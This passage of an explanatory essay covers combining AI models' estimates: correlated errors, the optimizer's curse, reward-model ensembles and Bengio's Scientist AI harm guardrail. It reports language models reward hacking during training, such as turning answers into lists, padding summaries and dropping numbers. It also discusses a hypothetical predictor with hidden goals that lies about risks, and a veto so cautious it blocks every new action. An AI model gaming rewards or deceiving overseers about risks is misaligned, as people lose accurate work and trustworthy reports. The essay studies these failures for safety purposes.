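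The easiest way to vary a panel is to give its members different instructions. In *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), giving copies of a model different personas lowered the correlation between their errors only from 0.69 to 0.65. The table compares this with other changes.

| Change | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt or reordering the options | Nine judges still count as about 2.2 votes | Kohli |
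| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Nine judges count as 1.9 votes | Kohli |
| Different personas | Error correlation falls by 0.04 | *Social Chain of Thought* |
| More randomness in the answers | Team error changes by about 1% at most | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| Mixing five models of similar accuracy | Error is 6.6% lower than in teams of copies | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| Allowing web search | Brier score falls by 4.3% | Schröder and colleagues |
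| Changing the search provider | Brier score changes by up to 0.043, against 0.027 between the best and worst of four models | Tao and colleagues |

The last two rows measure how accurate individual models are, not how independent their errors are. If every model searched the same pages, their forecasts could both improve and become more alike. Most of the difference between search providers came from one provider that did worse than the rest.

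Giving models different information is still likely to help more than giving them different prompts. Tao and colleagues examined cases where the models did much worse than the market. Public facts the models had not found accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as facts they had misread. Another search provider had often returned the missing fact, and about four in five pages appeared in only one of the four providers' results. A direct test would give each model on a panel its own source and measure how far the correlation between their errors falls.

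If the town with the flood wall asked five language models about its river, all five might rely on the same published study and answer 2%. Rewording the question would not give them any information about the ageing dam upstream. Giving all five the engineer's inspection report could improve every answer, but the town would still have only one inspection.

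## Letting an AI system act on the combined belief

The town has only two options, to build the wall or not. An AI system that managed the river could compare thousands, such as every height of wall along every stretch of bank, and choose the one its models rate highest. The more options it compares, the more likely it is to choose one that the models overrate.

### The optimizer's curse

When an AI system picks the action with the highest of many estimated values, that estimate is probably much too high, so the action tends to turn out worse than expected, even if the estimates are right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

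Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good, and a model estimates the value of each with an independent error that follows a bell curve centred on zero. The system picks the action with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.2 standard deviations, so the model overstates the chosen action's value by that much on average. Averaging 28 independent models divides the standard deviation by √28, which reduces the overstatement to 0.6 of a single model's standard deviations. But if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, as in the US COVID-19 hub, the standard deviation of the average is √(0.6 + 0.4/28) = 0.78 times a single model's, and the overstatement is still 2.5 of a single model's standard deviations.

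| Actions compared | One model | 28 independent models | 28 models with error correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

So far the curse only causes disappointment, because every action is equally good. Suppose there is also a familiar action that is truly better than the rest by one standard deviation, and the system's estimate of its value is exact. With 28 independent models, the system will almost always choose the familiar action, because the best-looking alternative seems only 0.6 standard deviations better than it is. With one model, or 28 correlated ones, the system will almost always choose a worse action. This kind of search favours the actions whose values the models estimate least accurately.

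The example assumes that the errors for different actions are independent. If a model overestimates the value of every action by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the curse disappears. Choosing the best of a thousand slight variations on one wall is therefore less dangerous than choosing the best of a thousand different schemes, because the variations share much of their error.

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. If the true values have variance *V* and the errors have variance *E*, the analyst multiplies the estimate's distance from that expectation by *V*/(*V* + *E*). This works only if *E* is right. If *V* is 1, the correct factor for the 28 correlated models is 0.62, but an analyst who thought they were independent would use 0.97. That analyst would expect the best of 1,000 actions to be worth 4.0 more than the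 average action, when it would be worth only about 2.6 more.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have run into this problem in training. They often collect human judgements of which answers are better, train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, then train the language model to get high scores from it. The language model in effect searches a vast number of possible answers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the model finds answers that score well for reasons other than their quality.

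An obvious defence is to average several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. They trained five base models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different base models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time in two of the three tasks. Each reward model also scored its own top picks higher than the others did, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

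Averaging reward models helped, and it helped more when the models were more independent. In one test, reward models picked the best of a batch of summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether the pick was better than an ordinary summary. A single reward model's picks won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that shared a base model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different base models raised it to 90%.

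Training against the ensemble still produced reward hacking. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. When they trained for summary quality, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When they trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The reward models in the ensemble all scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the language model into answers unlike any in the human data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

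That work used models that are small by today's standards, but later results agree with it. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), training on an ensemble of *n* unbiased reward models approaches the best possible result at a rate of 1/√*n*. If the reward models share a bias, a larger ensemble brings the language model closer to what the biased average rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several models instead of an answer key to judge answers to school mathematics problems. Training went more smoothly than with one judge. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' scores kept rising, as also happened with a single judge.

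The main advantage of some newer ensembles is that they use less computing. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some whose members share most of their network, and others that average the members' internal parameters into a single model. Sharing more of the network saves computing but probably makes the members' errors more alike.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data. Another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by its Bayesian probability. The system could help human scientists, or check the actions that a separate AI agent proposes and block the risky ones.

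An average across theories may not block a disastrous action if the theory that predicts the disaster has little weight. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, therefore suggested that the system reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. An action that passes this test is safe if the true theory is among the plausible ones.

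Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state the veto as a theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right but nobody knows which. The majority can outvote that member if the committee averages its estimates of harm, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as that member's.

### How the harm bound works

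The theorem covers an agent whose own actions affect what it observes. It proceeds as follows:

1. List the theories and give each a prior probability. The true theory must be on the list, with a prior above zero.
2. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation.
3. Choose a small number *δ*, the chance of failure that is acceptable. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's probability never falls below *δ* times its prior.
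4. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the total for itself and all the theories above it. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's prior, the true theory is always kept whenever step 3 holds.
5. For a proposed action, find the highest probability of harm under any theory kept. The true probability of harm is no higher. Block the action if this number exceeds a chosen limit.

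Most of the work is in the third step. Let *π* be the current probability of the true theory, *p*(*z*) the probability it gives to the next observation *z*, and *m*(*z*) the average probability over all the theories. Bayes' rule multiplies *π* by *p*(*z*)/*m*(*z*), so it multiplies 1/*π* by *m*(*z*)/*p*(*z*). Because the observations really do follow *p*, the average of that factor is

Σ *p*(*z*) × *m*(*z*)/*p*(*z*) = Σ *m*(*z*),

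which is at most 1. So 1/*π* does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/*δ* is at most *δ*.

If the town gave each of its three models a prior of one-third and set *δ* at 5%, *α* would have to be just under 1.7%. After two floods in 40 years, all three models are still on the list, so the bound on the yearly chance of a flood is 12%. The 12% model would drop out only after another 30 years without a flood. Until then, the bound gives the same answer as the worst-case rule.

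Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns and learned from the rewards, but the game exploded if a reward was too high. With a small *α*, the veto blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large *α*, explosions were frequent. With values in between, the veto did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged the theories. The game did not test the most important assumption, that the true theory is on the list, because it always was.

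Small risks also added up in the game. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% chance of an explosion per action. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would have a 93% chance of causing one.

### If no theory on the list is true

If no theory on the list is true, the third step of the proof fails, because the observations don't follow the *p* of any of them. Which theory survives may then depend on chance, as with the two wrong models of a fair coin. If heads meant harm and only the 0.4 model survived, the guardrail would report a 40% chance of harm when the true chance was 50%.

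The error can be much larger when every theory leaves out the same mechanism. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of the ageing dam above the town and uses the town's three river models as its theories. None of the models includes a dam failure. The system proposes filling the reservoir completely so it can release less water during storms. All three models predict fewer floods, so even the highest estimate of harm is low and the guardrail allows the action. Searching over many actions makes this mistake more likely, because an action will look unusually good if the models leave out its main danger.

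*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the theorem, argues that this assumption brings back the original problem. To know that the guarantee applies, a developer would have to check that the system's theories include one that is right about everything relevant to harm, and a developer who could check that would hardly need the guarantee. The note still calls the theorem a genuine result and a useful first step. That is fair, because the theorem protects against giving too little weight to a correct theory, which is one of several real dangers.

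### Could the list include everything?

Bengio's answer is to make the list of theories enormous. Theories could be computer programs of any length, with shorter programs getting higher priors. The list would then include any theory a scientist could write down.

This causes a different problem for the worst-case veto. If each extra bit of length halves a program's prior, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and *α* must be smaller still. For any action that nobody has tried, a program that copies the true theory but adds "this action causes a disaster" fits all past data equally well. If the addition takes 50 bits, that program is about 10¹⁵ times less probable than the true theory, but still far too probable to be removed from the list. The veto would therefore block every new action. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of excessive caution among their open problems.

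No computer can examine every program either, so a real system would train a neural network to estimate which theories are plausible. Bengio sees a serious danger that the network might give almost no probability to a theory that deserves a lot. Sampling theories from the network would not reveal the error, because the network would almost never produce that theory. Bengio would reduce the danger by having the system read the whole scientific literature, so that it missed only theories that people had also missed. That would be a big improvement over three river models, but it would not have helped with the Pacific if nobody had yet described the missing process.

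### The 2026 safety argument

LawZero's newer design avoids the excessive caution by going back to averages. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm by too much. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working and gives a 30% chance that saying so would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

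The main worry in the 2026 paper is that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals, which would lie about risks in order to bring something about. The training therefore never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, only for fitting a fixed set of data. The paper then bounds the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

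*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data about equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody can calculate either number directly. The argument for both being small is that serious harm would take many coordinated lies, which random errors are unlikely to produce and training does not encourage.

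The bound does not cover harm that the ideal Bayesian probabilities miss. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if it would cause too much harm according to those probabilities given the data, whatever the real chance of harm is. If the probabilities leave out dam failure, a predictor that approves filling the reservoir counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues also assume that a correct theory exists among those the system can express. They support this by pointing out that language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model, but that does not show that unknown models can be expressed too.

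LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says its argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could be used to train an agent with similar guarantees. Such an agent would compare many actions, so it would also have to deal with the optimizer's curse.

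### When the AI writes the models

An AI system can also write the candidate models itself. In the study by Bhide and colleagues, a language model read a description of a forecasting problem and wrote 250 candidate programs without seeing any data. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that didn't run, and fitted the rest to losses from wildfires, floods or hurricanes in 20 US counties. They then compared BMA with a version of stacking that penalizes weights that differ from BMA's.

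BMA gave a single program a probability near 1 (see the section on Bayes' rule), but the data did not justify this. For hurricanes, stacking put almost all its weight on two other programs and scored about as well as BMA on ten new counties, so the data were too few to show which programs to trust.

The combined flood forecasts had a more basic problem, because they had almost ruled out at least one of the losses in the data. Both methods had a log score of −370 on the new counties (higher is better). Even if that is the total for all ten, it averages −37 per county. A forecast that treated every loss up to $10 billion as equally likely would score about −9 per county, with losses measured in millions of dollars. Changing the weights made no difference, and a user who looked only at the weights would not have noticed the problem.

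An automated system should therefore compare its best model with new data, and be able to conclude that none of its models is good enough. It would then need to invent a better one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that inventing concepts the designers did not supply is still an unsolved problem, and warns that automated science could also automate error.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is to show how much the models disagree alongside their average. This works for errors that differ between models, but a search for the best action tends to pick one that the models all overestimate. In the example with 1,000 actions and 28 correlated models, about 98% of the overestimate for the winning action comes from error common to all the models. Their estimates for that action have a standard deviation of 0.63, no more than for any other action. An analyst who treated the models as independent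 would calculate a standard error of 0.12 for their average, when the average was 2.5 too high.

Eisenstein and colleagues penalised disagreement between reward models by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. This did slightly better than the plain mean with small reward models on one task, but how the scores were combined made little difference overall. The method could not penalise the lists, because the reward models all scored them highly.

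A system can also stop and ask a person when its models disagree. Kohli's nine language-model judges provide some support for this, since the majority was wrong about four times as often when the judges disagreed as when they were unanimous. Deferring when the models disagree would catch many errors with a modest amount of human review. It would miss errors that all the models share, and a system that acts only when its models agree has a reason to look for actions that they all misjudge.

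Waiting for a person is not always safe either. If a storm is filling the reservoir, leaving the gates as they are may be the worst option. Bengio and colleagues note that their guardrail is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. They add that an agent needs some other cautious action to fall back on.

Preferring reversible actions has the least direct evidence behind it, because none of these experiments tested it. The argument for it is that a trial produces new information. If the system tries its top-rated action on a small scale and the result is 2.5 standard deviations below the estimate, the shared error becomes visible, and the system can go back to what it did before. But the system also relies on the models to judge whether an action is reversible. Under all three river models, filling the reservoir would count as reversible because the operator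 could empty it the next day, which is true only if the dam holds. Some harms also appear too late for a trial to reveal them.

Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, chose experiments that would distinguish between its competing hypotheses. This is an efficient way to find the best hypothesis on a list, but it gives no reason to run an experiment when every hypothesis predicts the same result. Such an experiment may be the only one that could show that all the hypotheses are wrong. A system that acts on combined models should therefore also test some of the predictions on which the models agree.

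The experiments better support two other precautions: limiting the search and checking results against a source that the models did not share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy rose before it fell, so stopping earlier would have kept the gain. The researchers could see the fall because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was a separate language model that had not seen their human data than when it was a larger reward model trained on the same data. However, a shorter search may miss a good action, and an outside check, such as inspecting the dam before raising the water in the reservoir, requires someone to know what to measure.
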